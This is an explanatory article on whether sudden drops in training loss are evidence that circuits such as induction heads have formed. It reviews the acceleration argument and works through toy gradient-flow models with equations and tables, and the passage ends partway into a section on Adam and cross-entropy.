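# Sudden drops in training loss as evidence of circuit formation

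## What is a phase change in training loss, and what is a circuit?

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to reduce its errors on a set of examples. The loss measures those errors. In most training runs, the loss falls smoothly, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. In some runs, it instead stays almost flat for a while, drops within a short stretch of training, and levels off again. Many researchers call this pattern a phase change, whatever causes it, and call the flat part before the drop a plateau.

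One popular explanation for a sudden drop in loss is that a circuit has formed. A circuit is a group of parts in a trained network that work together on one job, such as continuing a phrase that appeared earlier in a text. If no part lowers the loss by itself, training strengthens each part only weakly at first, and more strongly as the others take shape. The circuit then forms quickly and the loss drops. This explanation makes it easy to infer a new circuit from any sudden drop, but whether that inference is sound is a separate question.

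The subject belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network's internals compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that field, treats sudden transitions as part of the study of how models learn.

### Loss, gradients and training steps

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next in a text. Its loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6 nats. The training loss curve shows how the average loss over many tokens changes during training.

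The gradient gives, for each parameter, the direction and rate at which a small change in that parameter changes the loss. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way against it:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

θ stands for all the parameters, *L* for the loss and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the move. A training step is one such move, computed from one batch of examples. If η is small, a step lowers the loss on that batch by about η‖∇*L*‖², the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. So when the loss barely changes, the gradient is usually small, although noisy batches or oversized steps can keep the loss from falling even when the gradient is large. For the loss to fall faster and faster, either the gradient or the learning rate must grow.

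Training loss is measured on the examples a network learns from, and test loss is measured on examples held back from training. The two can differ greatly when a network memorises its training examples. In grokking, for example, test loss falls suddenly long after training loss has fallen. A language model that sees each piece of text only once has little chance to memorise it, so its training and test losses are nearly equal.

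One can also plot the loss on a single kind of example. Suppose one token in fifty completes a phrase from earlier in the text, and the model suddenly learns to predict those tokens, lowering its loss on each by 2 nats. The average loss falls by only 0.04 nats, so a large drop in the loss on repeated phrases appears as a small one in the overall curve.

A network trained on only one task can show the full phase change, a plateau followed by a sudden drop. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on examples made of two labelled images and a third to label, which belonged to the same class as one of the first two. There were five possible labels, so random guessing would give a loss of ln 5, or 1.61 nats. The loss levelled off at ln 2, about 0.69 nats, by which point the network had learned that the answer was one of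 the two labels shown, but not which one. Then the loss fell abruptly to nearly zero, and accuracy rose from about 50% to 99.99%.

### Circuits and attention heads

The word "circuit" comes from work on image-recognition networks. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a circuit as a computational subgraph, meaning a set of features, such as a detector for curves at a certain angle, and the weights that connect them. In one of its examples, detectors of lines and simple curves feed a more sophisticated curve detector. In language models, the word covers any set of separately learned components that interact to carry out an identifiable computation.

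Attention heads are the best-understood components of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. An attention head moves information between positions by reading from the vectors at earlier positions and adding what it reads to the vector at the current one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that this involves two separable operations.

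The head has to select where to read. It computes a query from the current position and a key from each position it could read from, and the better a key matches the query, the more weight that position receives. This weight is what "attention" means, and a head "attends" to the positions with high weight. The head also has to copy something. It computes a value from each position, takes the weighted sum of the values, and passes the sum through an output matrix before adding it to the current vector. In symbols, with *q*, *k* and *v* for query, key and value:

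$$a_{ij} \propto \exp(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Training has to get both halves right, because a head is useful only if it attends to the correct position and copies the right thing from it.

### One repeated sequence, step by step

The standard example of a circuit in a language model is the induction circuit, which consists of a previous-token head in one layer and an induction head in a later layer. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed this circuit through the training of dozens of models. The circuit continues sequences that occurred earlier in the text. If token A is at position 5, token B is at position 6, and A appears again at position 20, the circuit predicts B for position 21.

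1. In the earlier layer, at position 6, the query of the previous-token head matches the key of the position just before. The head copies the identity of the token there into the vector at position 6. That vector now holds two facts: the token here is B, and the token before it was A. The head does the same at every other position.
2. In the later layer, at position 20, the induction head forms its query from the current token, A. It forms its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. The key at position 6 therefore stands for A, and it matches the query.
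3. The value that the induction head takes from position 6 is the token that stands there. The head copies B to position 20 and so raises the probability of B as the next token.

This wiring is called K-composition because the output of one head enters the keys of another. Q-composition can produce the same behaviour. In it, the earlier head passes on the position of the previous A, and the later head reads from the position after it. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes both.

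Without the induction head, position 6 still holds the information that A came before it, but no head carries that information to position 20, where the model makes its prediction. The previous-token head wrote the identity of the token at position 19 into position 20, but that doesn't help the model predict B.

If we remove only the previous-token head, the query at position 20 still represents A, but the key at position 6 represents only B, so the two no longer match. The query instead matches position 5, which holds A, and the head copies A from there. Olsson and colleagues explain that a head computes its attention score from the two positions it compares, so the score cannot depend on the token before the attended one unless an earlier head has copied information about that token into the attended position.

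Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer model built only from attention can still learn which tokens tend to follow which, as well as patterns of the form "if this token appeared earlier and that one is current, raise the probability of a third". For example, it can learn that "Dursley" is more likely after "Mrs" if the text has already mentioned a Dursley. But it has to learn each pattern separately, whereas the induction circuit works for any tokens A and B.

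Neither head can predict B alone, but it is less certain that each is useless alone. In ordinary text, a previous-token head may well reduce the loss by itself, because the last two tokens together predict the next one better than the last token alone. Singh and colleagues write only that "presumably" neither head is useful on its own.

The two-head description is close to what real models do, though not complete. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported replacing each head's attention in a two-layer model with an idealised version. For the previous-token head, exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by removing that head. For the induction head, a simple version of the induction rule recovered about 65% of the corresponding difference, and extending the rule to match on two preceding tokens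 as well as one recovered another 10%.

### What happened in 34 language models

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, using snapshots from a single training run of each. Some were small, with one to six layers, and the others had between 13 million and 13 billion parameters. They wanted to know where in-context learning comes from, meaning the ability to use earlier text to predict later tokens better. They defined the in-context learning score as the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. The score is negative because later tokens are easier to predict, and they mostly discuss its size.

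In models with more than one layer, the size of the score was below 0.15 nats early in training. It rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there, in both small and large models. At 0.4 nats, a model gives the correct token, on geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

Induction heads appeared in the same window of training. To find them, Olsson and colleagues gave the models a repeated sequence of random tokens and measured how much attention each head paid to the token that would come next if the repetition continued. This prefix-matching score jumped for some heads just as the in-context learning score rose.

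The overall training loss also showed a small bump in the window, where it fell more steeply than just before or just after. Everywhere else the curve kept getting shallower. The bump is a weaker sign than a plateau followed by a sharp drop, because the total loss was already falling when it began. The in-context learning score, by contrast, was flat, then steep, then flat again.

On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at predicting the last token of "Dursleys", a name the passage had already used. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had always been followed by "Dursley" until then. An induction circuit would produce both changes.

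One-layer models had no induction heads, no bump and no comparable rise in the score. This fits the argument that the circuit needs two layers, but Olsson and colleagues call it pretty weak evidence by itself, because one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many other ways. They then tested an altered architecture.

So far, the evidence shows only that several things changed at about the same time. It is hard to say how closely the changes coincided in the larger models, because Olsson and colleagues saved 15 or fewer snapshots of each, at doubling intervals. Most of these models have only about one snapshot between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The small models have far more frequent snapshots, one every 50 steps.

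According to the main text, no scheduled change in the learning rate matches the window. But the technical details put the phase change in the small models at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, and the learning rate was still ramping up over the first 1.5 billion. The one-layer models had the same ramp but no bump, so the ramp alone cannot have caused the bump. It may still have affected the bump's timing or steepness.

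Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the point at which induction heads emerge depends on the batch size *B* and the context size *C*, the length of text the model sees at once. Model size made no significant difference. In their fitted rule, the number of training tokens at emergence is proportional to *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38. If the batch size doubles, the heads therefore emerge after about 55% more tokens but fewer training steps.

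Olsson and colleagues also removed induction heads from small trained models and found that in-context learning decreased. This is causal evidence that the heads contribute to in-context learning once they have formed, but it doesn't explain why they formed so abruptly.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Singh and colleagues note that the sharp change is "often believed" to come from the interaction between two heads in different layers. At least three claims are in play when people discuss it:

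- Components that are useful only together accelerate each other's learning.
- Circuits therefore form with sudden drops in the loss.
- A sudden drop in the loss shows that a circuit has formed.

The claim about acceleration is causal, and one could test it by interfering with one component and observing the other. Predicting a drop in loss also requires assuming that the acceleration is strong enough, and that the circuit helps predict enough tokens, for the drop to be visible in the plotted loss.

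Reading a circuit off a drop takes more than that, because the inference runs in the opposite direction. Grant that interacting components always accelerate each other and that every circuit arrives with a drop. Nothing follows about how often the loss drops when no circuit is forming, and the inference depends on exactly that number. Suppose a circuit forms in 10 out of 100 stretches of training, with a sudden drop each time. If 5% of the other 90 stretches also contain a sudden drop, for unrelated reasons, then about 69% of all drops mark a circuit. If 30% of them do, the figure is 27%. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.)

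A drop in loss does not show which circuit formed, even when a circuit caused it. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by measuring the attention of individual heads, not from the bump in the loss. They raise the possibility that during the bump the models learned a more general ability to combine the work of different layers, and that induction heads were one of several mechanisms this made possible.

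## Why would the components of a circuit speed up each other's learning?

Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum gave the best-known version of the acceleration argument in a 2022 write-up of their grokking research, and labelled it speculation. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) repeats it in an appendix as a hypothesis.

Both versions start from the puzzle of how networks manage to learn induction circuits. Gradient descent follows small changes that lower the loss, but each step of an algorithm is useful only if the other steps are there. One might therefore expect networks to learn only what linear regression learns, where each weight helps a little by itself. Nanda and Lieberum's explanation of why networks can also learn circuits predicts a sudden drop in the loss.

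### The argument, premise by premise

1. The components of a circuit, such as the two heads of an induction circuit, lower the loss only jointly.
2. The gradient on each component therefore depends on the quality of the others. It is small while they are poor and grows as they improve.
3. At the start of training, each component is slightly better than useless, so no gradient is exactly zero.
4. An improvement in one component therefore raises the gradients on the others, and their improvement raises its gradient in turn.

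The gradients then rise together, and the loss falls faster and faster until the circuit is nearly complete and there is little left to gain.

A toy calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a circuit has two components, each with a quality between 0 and 1, and the circuit's benefit is the product of the two qualities. If both are 0.01, raising one by 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the benefit. If both are 0.5, the same improvement adds 0.005, or 50 times as much. Gradient descent also takes larger steps when the gradient is larger, so the gain per training step is 50 × 50, or 2,500, times as large. Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris worked out the equations for cases of this kind.

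The product is an assumption that does not follow from the components being useful only together. Suppose a later head could use a previous-token head only once that head was nearly perfect. The two would still be useful only together, but partial progress on one would not increase the gradient on the other, and training might never leave the plateau. For attention heads, it is more plausible that usefulness grows gradually. A head that puts 10% of its attention on the previous token passes on a tenth of that token's value, and at 20% it passes on twice as much. Some experimental evidence also supports this. Barez and colleagues report that when Olsson and colleagues built the previous-token step into the architecture, the transition came earlier in deeper models.

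Whether larger gradients lead to faster learning depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Nanda and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser, which divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. A tiny but steady gradient then produces about as large a step as a big one. In the toy calculation, both components would improve at a constant pace and the gain per step would grow only fiftyfold, so the fall in loss would still accelerate, but much less. The original argument partly holds if random variation between batches is much larger than a weak gradient, because Adam then in effect divides by the size of the noise, and the average step again grows with the average gradient. Nanda and Lieberum asked whether phase changes might be peculiar to Adam and left the question open.

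### Why does either component begin to form?

The premise that each component starts out slightly useful needs justification. If neither head lowers the loss without the other, training doesn't push a network that has neither towards developing either one. Nanda and Lieberum offered three possible explanations and thought all three probably played some part.

One explanation, called the lottery-ticket explanation, is that a randomly initialised layer contains faint versions of many possible components, and its output is roughly their average. Most combinations of these components are useless, and their gradients average out to zero over many batches. A few combinations happen to lower the loss systematically, so their gradients don't cancel and training amplifies them. The name comes from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) summarises as the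 claim that some subnetworks, trained in isolation, match the accuracy of the whole network.

Another possibility is that the parameters drift in a random walk until the network happens to have a half-formed previous-token head and a half-formed induction head that work together, and that gradient descent then completes both.

The evolutionary explanation uses an analogy with the eye. A lens is useless without something behind it that detects light, but a light-sensitive membrane is useful by itself, so the membrane could evolve first and the lens later. Similarly, a previous-token head might form first because it helps a little by itself in ordinary text, and an induction head could then use it.

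This last explanation seems to fail for a task that Nanda and Lieberum studied. They generated sequences of random tokens, repeated a randomly chosen stretch later in each sequence, and trained a network to predict the repeated tokens. In one of their examples, 7 2 8 3 1 9 3 8 3 1 9 9 2 5, the stretch 8 3 1 9 occurs twice. Because the tokens are random, knowing the previous token doesn't help predict the next one unless the network can also find the earlier copy of the stretch. A previous-token head is therefore useless on its own, and an induction head needs it. The network still learned the task, with a sharp phase change.

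So a circuit can form even when its previous-token head has no independent use. But it may form differently in language models, where such a head is useful on its own. Nanda and Lieberum also said they had not verified that the network formed a standard induction circuit. They inferred that its heads must compose in some way, because a single attention head cannot pick out a position by looking at its neighbour.

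The induction head could also be useful on its own in this task, because copying alone should help. From the second token of the repeat onwards, the correct next token is always one that has already appeared. A head that copied earlier tokens indiscriminately would raise the probability of all of them, which is better than guessing from the whole vocabulary unless the sequence is so long that nearly every token has occurred. So the evolutionary explanation fails here for the previous-token head, but it may still hold for the copying half of the induction head.

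### A poor substitute can be enough

Nanda and Lieberum favoured the lottery-ticket explanation, mainly because of a specific example. An induction head might be slightly useful in combination with a head that attends evenly to all earlier tokens, because that head's output includes the previous token along with the others.

In the earlier example, A is at position 5, B at position 6 and A again at position 20. A head that attends evenly writes the average of all the tokens so far into each position. A makes up a sixth of that average at position 6 and a twelfth at position 12, and is absent at positions 1 to 4. A later head that attends to traces of A will therefore give position 6 more weight than any other position except 5, where A itself stands. Copying with those weights favours B slightly over every other token but A. This very poor induction circuit is still better than none, and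 sharpening either head improves it.

Theoretical work on simplified transformers supports this. In *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024), the first-layer keys start at zero, so first-layer attention is spread evenly over all tokens. The second-layer output matrix, which does the copying, still learns from a single gradient step, because the context always contains the correct answer while the other tokens are random and roughly cancel out over many examples. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) analyses a similar case in which the second-layer output matrix learns first, then the second-layer keys that do the matching, then the first-layer keys that find the previous token. Both analyses show that a useful gradient exists at the start, even if no head happens to be suited to the task at initialisation. However, they train the matrices one at a time, with one gradient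 step each, whereas ordinary training changes them all at once.

*Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021) describes the same pattern in an older type of network, translation models that combined a recurrent network with attention. Early in training, before they had learned where to attend, the models learned word translations from which words occurred together in paired sentences. Learning these translations then caused the models to learn where to attend.

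The plateau in Singh and colleagues' image-labelling task also fits this account. The network had already narrowed the answer down to the two labels shown, so it must have learned some copying before the drop. Copying may still have been incomplete at that point, and Singh and colleagues count it among the parts whose interaction produces the phase change.

### Luck at initialisation, or luck soon afterwards?

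Nanda and Lieberum thought a random walk could not be the main explanation, because an induction circuit occupies a very small region of the space of possible parameter settings. They also pointed to modular addition, where measurements of the network's internals showed steady progress well before test loss fell. This evidence rules out a random walk that lasts until the network reaches the finished solution, but not a short one at the very beginning followed by steady growth. Nanda has since acknowledged that a winning ticket at initialisation is hard to tell apart from one the network finds by chance within its first 200 steps or so.

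Later work on modular addition shows that starting conditions matter. Networks trained on this task represent numbers as points on circles. Each circle has its own frequency, which is how many times you go round it while counting through all the numbers. Many frequencies are present at initialisation, but only a few survive training. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* found that a frequency was more likely to survive if it began with a strong signal and a large gradient. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of a single neuron, that if all frequencies start equally strong, the one with the smallest initial misalignment comes to dominate.

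These results explain which of many equivalent solutions a network learns. They fit the idea that training amplifies a small early advantage, but they come from one task with an unusually tidy structure, and a circuit made of two attention heads may behave differently.

The evidence is weaker for induction heads. Nanda's list of open problems, *200 COP in MI Analysing Training Dynamics*, mentions small language models of several designs that were trained from the same initial weights on data in the same order. The same head became an induction head in every two-layer model, and another did in every three-layer model, though many other induction heads were not shared. The shared initial weights or the shared data order might explain this. Nanda proposes a more direct test, which is to train four models, find the heads that ended up least like induction heads, and start a new model from those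 heads' initial weights. If the lottery-ticket explanation is right, induction heads should form late or not at all in the new model.

### Four small tasks and a large claim

Nanda and Lieberum saw phase changes on four tasks.

| Task | Network | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | One-layer transformer | Add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113 |
| Five-digit addition | One-layer transformer | Write out the six digits of the sum |
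| Repeated subsequences | Two-layer, attention only | Continue a stretch of random tokens that occurred earlier |
| Skip trigrams | One-layer, attention only | Find the one token between 10 and 19 among tokens below 10, and output it |

In each case, the network had too much data for memorisation to explain the result. The modular addition network trained on 95% of all possible pairs of numbers, and the networks for the other tasks received newly generated examples throughout training. Cutting the data and adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, produced grokking on all four tasks instead.

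They then argued that if phase changes come from components that must work together, and if circuits do most of what a network does, phase changes should be happening all the time. The loss curve of a large model would look smooth only because it adds up many small drops at different times. They saw this directly in five-digit addition, where the loss on each digit had its own phase change. Each of the ten skip trigrams (one for each token from 10 to 19) also had one, all at about the same time. They also cited induction heads in language models, abilities that appear abruptly as models get larger, and a burst of chess concepts during the training of DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero.

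This evidence varies considerably in quality. Abilities that appear with model size are found by comparing separately trained models, so they provide little evidence about what happens during any one training run. Researchers could detect concepts in AlphaZero's network, but nobody had traced the circuits behind them. Of the four toy tasks, Nanda and Lieberum had fully worked out the network's algorithm only for modular addition. For the other three, they observed a sudden drop in loss and presumed that a circuit had formed.

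The skip-trigram task is harder to explain. The network has only one layer, so no head can build on another's output, but the loss still showed a phase change. The acceleration argument can cover this case if the components are the two halves of one head, attending and copying. That reading is reasonable, but nearly everything a transformer learns involves several matrices multiplied together, so almost any behaviour would count as having interacting components. To learn something from a phase change, one would have to say in advance which components should interact and name some behaviour that should be learned without a plateau.

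Nanda and Lieberum were confident that the phase changes on the toy tasks were real and that their account of the finished modular addition network was right. They were less sure why its circuit developed as it did, and they described the match between its rapid growth and their argument as "admittedly post-hoc". They wrote that their general explanation of phase changes was probably very incomplete and "could easily be totally wrong". *200 COP in MI Analysing Training Dynamics* calls the idea that most circuits form suddenly a "personal prediction". Nanda later added that the claim needed much more evidence from real models.

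### When the premises hold only in part

The previous-token head is probably useful by itself in ordinary text. If so, it has a substantial gradient from the start and can develop before there is an induction head. By the time the induction head begins to form, the previous-token head already works well, so the induction head learns quickly. The loss on repeated phrases may still fall slowly and then fast, but the slow stretch need last no longer than the previous-token head takes to form. How sudden the drop looks would then depend mostly on when and how fast that head forms. Its independent use can also hinder the circuit if it trains the head to do something slightly different from what the circuit needs.

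Singh and colleagues found that first-layer heads directly reduced the loss early in training. By the end of training, removing their direct contribution to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. This shows that the circuit's first-layer heads were useful on their own early in training, but not that they were useful because they attended to the previous token. Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads may have been using skip trigrams.

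Having many weak copies of a component can also speed up learning. With eight candidate induction heads instead of one, there is a greater chance that at least one starts out well matched to a previous-token head, and the heads' small contributions add up. Singh and colleagues tested this by training their network with only one of its eight second-layer heads switched on, once for each head. The network eventually learned the task with any one of the heads, but the phase change came at a different time for each, and learning was slower than with all eight.

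Components that complete each other speed up each other's learning, but interchangeable components should slow each other down. Once one induction head predicts the right answer, there is less error left for the others to remove, so their gradients shrink. In the full network, the head that had learned fastest alone emerged first and became the strongest. But the head that came second had been the third slowest when trained alone, and Singh and colleagues suggest that the leading head may have helped it along. The leading head could do this by improving the previous-token heads in the first layer, which the other induction heads can then use too.

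If a poor substitute for a component already works a little, the plateau will not be perfectly flat, and the components need not develop together. In the top-down order of *Birth of a Transformer*, matching becomes useful once the model can copy, and finding the previous token becomes useful once it can match. Each part helps the next, and later parts need not help earlier ones. The loss could fall faster and faster under this one-way sequence as well as under the mutual reinforcement that Nanda and Lieberum described, so we cannot tell the two apart from the shape of the curve alone.

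## What do the equations of the simplest cases show?

The toy calculation with two components whose qualities multiply becomes more informative if we let training change both of them. Call the qualities *a* and *b*. In an induction circuit, *a* would stand for how well the previous-token head works and *b* for how well the induction head works. The circuit is complete when *ab* = 1, and the loss is half the squared shortfall:

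$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - ab)^2$$

Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, turns training into two differential equations:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1 - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(1 - ab)$$

Time *t* is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001, one unit of time is 1,000 steps. The factor 1 − *ab* is the error that remains. The other factor expresses the acceleration argument, since it makes *a* change at a rate proportional to *b*, and *b* at a rate proportional to *a*.

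### Two components with a small, equal start

If *a* and *b* start equal, they stay equal. Their product *u* = *ab* then follows the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing in a limited space:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = (a^2 + b^2)(1 - ab) = 2u(1 - u), \qquad u(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (1/u_0 - 1)\,e^{-2t}}$$

Here *u*₀ is the starting value of *u*. The chain rule gives the speed at which the loss falls:

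$$-\frac{dL}{dt} = (1 - ab)^2\,(a^2 + b^2)$$

For equal components, the loss falls at a rate of 2*u*(1 − *u*)², where *u* is the product *ab*. Starting from *a* = *b* = 0.1, the loss is 0.49 and falls at about 0.02 per unit of time. The fall speeds up until *u* reaches one third, at about *t* = 1.95, when the rate is 8/27, or about 0.30, which is 15 times the initial rate. *u* reaches one half at *t* = 2.3. If both components start at 0.01 instead, *u* reaches one half at *t* = 4.6.

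With only one component, the loss is ½(1 − *a*)² and *a* grows at a rate of 1 − *a*. No other component reduces the gradient, so it is largest when the error is largest, at the start. From *a* = 0.1, the loss initially falls at 0.81 per unit of time, then more and more slowly.

The following table gives the loss over time for these cases and for an unequal start, which I discuss below as the case of one finished component.

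| Time | One component, from 0.1 | Two, both from 0.1 | Two, both from 0.01 | Two, from 1 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.405 | 0.490 | 0.500 | 0.490 |
| 1 | 0.055 | 0.433 | 0.499 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.208 | 0.495 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.462 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.297 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.049 | 0.000 |
| 6 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The two-component curves have the shape of a phase change, but their steep part is no faster than learning with a single component. With two equal components, *u* takes ln 9, or about 2.2, units of time to climb from 10% to 90% of its final value, however small it was at the start, and a single component takes exactly as long. The steep part is fast only compared with the slow learning before it. The interaction between the components adds a delay, and the longer the delay, the more abrupt the same fall in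 loss looks on a plot of the whole run.

### Why the plateau is a saddle point

At *a* = *b* = 0 both gradients are zero, although the loss would fall if *a* and *b* grew together. Such a setting is called a saddle point. A network that starts exactly there never moves, and one that starts nearby moves slowly. The sum and the difference of the two components show how it gets away:

$$\frac{d(a+b)}{dt} = (a+b)(1-ab), \qquad \frac{d(a-b)}{dt} = -(a-b)(1-ab)$$

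Near the saddle point, the sum of the two components grows exponentially and their difference shrinks. Because the growth is exponential, each tenfold reduction in the starting values lengthens the wait by ln 10, or about 2.3. If the components start at exactly 0.1 and −0.1, their sum is zero and gradient flow carries them into the saddle point, where they stay, though any small disturbance would free them.

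### One finished component removes the plateau

Suppose *a* starts at 1 and *b* at 0.01. Their product is 0.01, so the initial loss is the same as when both start at 0.1. But *a*² + *b*² is now 1 instead of 0.02, so the loss falls 50 times as fast at the start, and it never falls faster afterwards. The product reaches one half at about *t* = 0.6, roughly a quarter of the time it takes when both start at 0.1.

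We can calculate how unequal *a* and *b* must be at the start to remove the acceleration. Because *a*² and *b*² grow at the same speed, *a*² − *b*² stays constant throughout training. If we call this constant *c*, then *a*² + *b*² equals √(*c*² + 4*u*²). Substituting this into the speed of the fall shows that a run with a small initial product has an accelerating stretch only if *c* lies between −0.41 and 0.41. If *b* starts near zero, a starting value of *a* above about 0.64 is therefore enough to remove the acceleration.

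In this case, the components are still useful only together, because no value of *a* lowers the loss while *b* is zero. But the loss curve has no plateau, because a good value of *a* gives *b* a strong gradient from the first step. A circuit can therefore satisfy the central premise of the acceleration argument and still form without a phase change.

### Three and four components

With *n* components that all start at the same value *x*, the loss is ½(1 − *x*ⁿ)² and each component obeys

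$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^{\,n-1}(1 - x^n)$$

Each component's gradient now contains the product of all the others. At *x* = 0.1, that product is 0.1 for two components but 0.001 for four. The table shows how long *x*ⁿ takes to reach one half.

| Components | Each starts at 0.1 | Each starts at 0.01 | Product starts at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 99 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 49.7 | 5,000 | 4.7 |

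Starting each component ten times smaller adds 2.3 units of time to the wait for two components, but makes the wait about ten times as long for three and a hundred times as long for four. Much of this difference arises because the product starts smaller when it has more components. If the product starts at 0.01 in every case, as in the last column, four components take only about twice as long as two. The time to climb from 10% to 90% hardly changes with the number of components. It is 2.2 units for two, 2.0 for three and 1.8 for four.

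*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) proves a version of this for networks with many units per layer and a smooth activation function, the nonlinear step between layers. The first *r* layers start at a small scale ε and the rest at ordinary size. The time to leave the saddle point doesn't grow as ε shrinks if *r* = 1. It grows like ln(1/ε) if *r* = 2 and like 1/ε^(*r*−2) if *r* is 3 or more. Adding more layers of ordinary size changes only the constant factor. This agrees with the scalar case of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.01, where only one of the two components starts small and there is no plateau.

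Rawal and DeWeese checked the law by simulating training with one to six small layers. For each number of layers, they fitted a single constant at one starting scale and predicted the escape time at the others. The predictions closely matched the times measured over 12 random starts. Their proof requires a single output, squared loss, and a target that has some linear correlation with the input, so that the network receives a signal while it is still near zero.

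They also found that a target made of several nonlinear features does not necessarily produce several drops. When the network has one output, its overlaps with all the features grow together as it leaves the saddle point, in proportions that the data and the target set in advance. So even in a model where the acceleration argument works well, there can be fewer drops than features learned.

### From two numbers to two vectors

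A real component is a matrix or a vector with many entries, most of which are wrong at the start. In 2022, Jermyn and Shlegeris studied the simplest problem with this feature. The task is to reproduce a target matrix of rank 1, meaning a matrix in which every entry is an entry of one vector times an entry of another. Call the target vectors **a** and **b** and the learned ones **x** and **y**. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors over all entries, and gradient flow gives

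$$\frac{d\mathbf{x}}{dt} = (\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{y})\,\mathbf{a} - |\mathbf{y}|^2\,\mathbf{x}, \qquad \frac{d\mathbf{y}}{dt} = (\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{b} - |\mathbf{x}|^2\,\mathbf{y}$$

The first term in each equation moves a learned vector towards its target, at a speed that depends on how well the other vector matches its own target. The second term shrinks the learned vector. If the targets have length 1 and both learned vectors already point in the right directions, only their lengths *p* and *q* are left to learn, and the equations reduce to the scalar case, *dp*/*dt* = *q*(1 − *pq*).

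Random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular to any given target, so almost all of **x** and **y** is noise at first. Training goes through four stages. First, the noise decays exponentially and the loss falls with it. The loss then levels off because the correct parts of the vectors are still small. As those parts strengthen each other, the loss drops again, then flattens out. Jermyn and Shlegeris saw the same sequence in simulations.

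The early fall can halve the loss before the network has learned much about the target. If all four vectors have length 1, the initial loss is about 1, and removing the noise lowers it to about 0.5, the loss of a network that outputs zero everywhere.

### More directions, and then no plateau

Jermyn and Shlegeris next raised the target's rank by adding up several products of two vectors, and they let the network learn the same number of products. Low-rank targets behaved like rank-1 targets. With vectors of 100 entries, a target of rank 10 had a longer plateau. At rank 100, the highest possible, there was no plateau. The loss fell exponentially and then along a power law, with no second drop.

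Their explanation is that 100 random vectors in 100 dimensions span the whole space, so every target direction overlaps with some combination of them and the gradient has something to strengthen from the first step. Different directions also develop at different times, which smooths out any remaining sudden changes. This explanation fits the full-rank case well. It fits the comparison between ranks 1 and 10 less well, because more vectors should have given each target a better chance of a close match and so a shorter plateau.

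The full-rank network still multiplies two learned matrices, and each is useless if the other is zero. Like the unequal scalar start, whose components are also useful only together, it has a loss curve without a plateau. In both cases, one component is good enough from the beginning to make the other useful.

Jermyn and Shlegeris also built an artificial attention head from four learned matrices, leaving out the step that turns matching scores into attention weights. Their loss function, which they called "totally artificial", compared the head directly with a target head, so the head never had to predict anything. The matrices form two pairs, and the gradient on each matrix depends on how closely the product of the other pair matches that pair's target. That match can be negative at the start, and the gradient then points away from the target. But many combinations of matrices give the same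 head, such as those that differ only in the signs of two matrices, so a good solution is probably never far away. In their simulation with matrices of rank 2, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped suddenly. Singh and colleagues later used a simpler model, with three vectors, for the induction circuit itself.

They concluded that tasks needing several components at once naturally produce S-shaped loss curves, and asked whether any low-rank task of this kind does not. In the two-number case, the unequal start shows that the answer depends on the starting point as well as the task.

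### Adam, weight decay and cross-entropy

These models use squared loss and plain gradient descent, whereas language models use cross-entropy loss (−ln *p* of the next token) and usually Adam. Nanda asked in a reply what would change.

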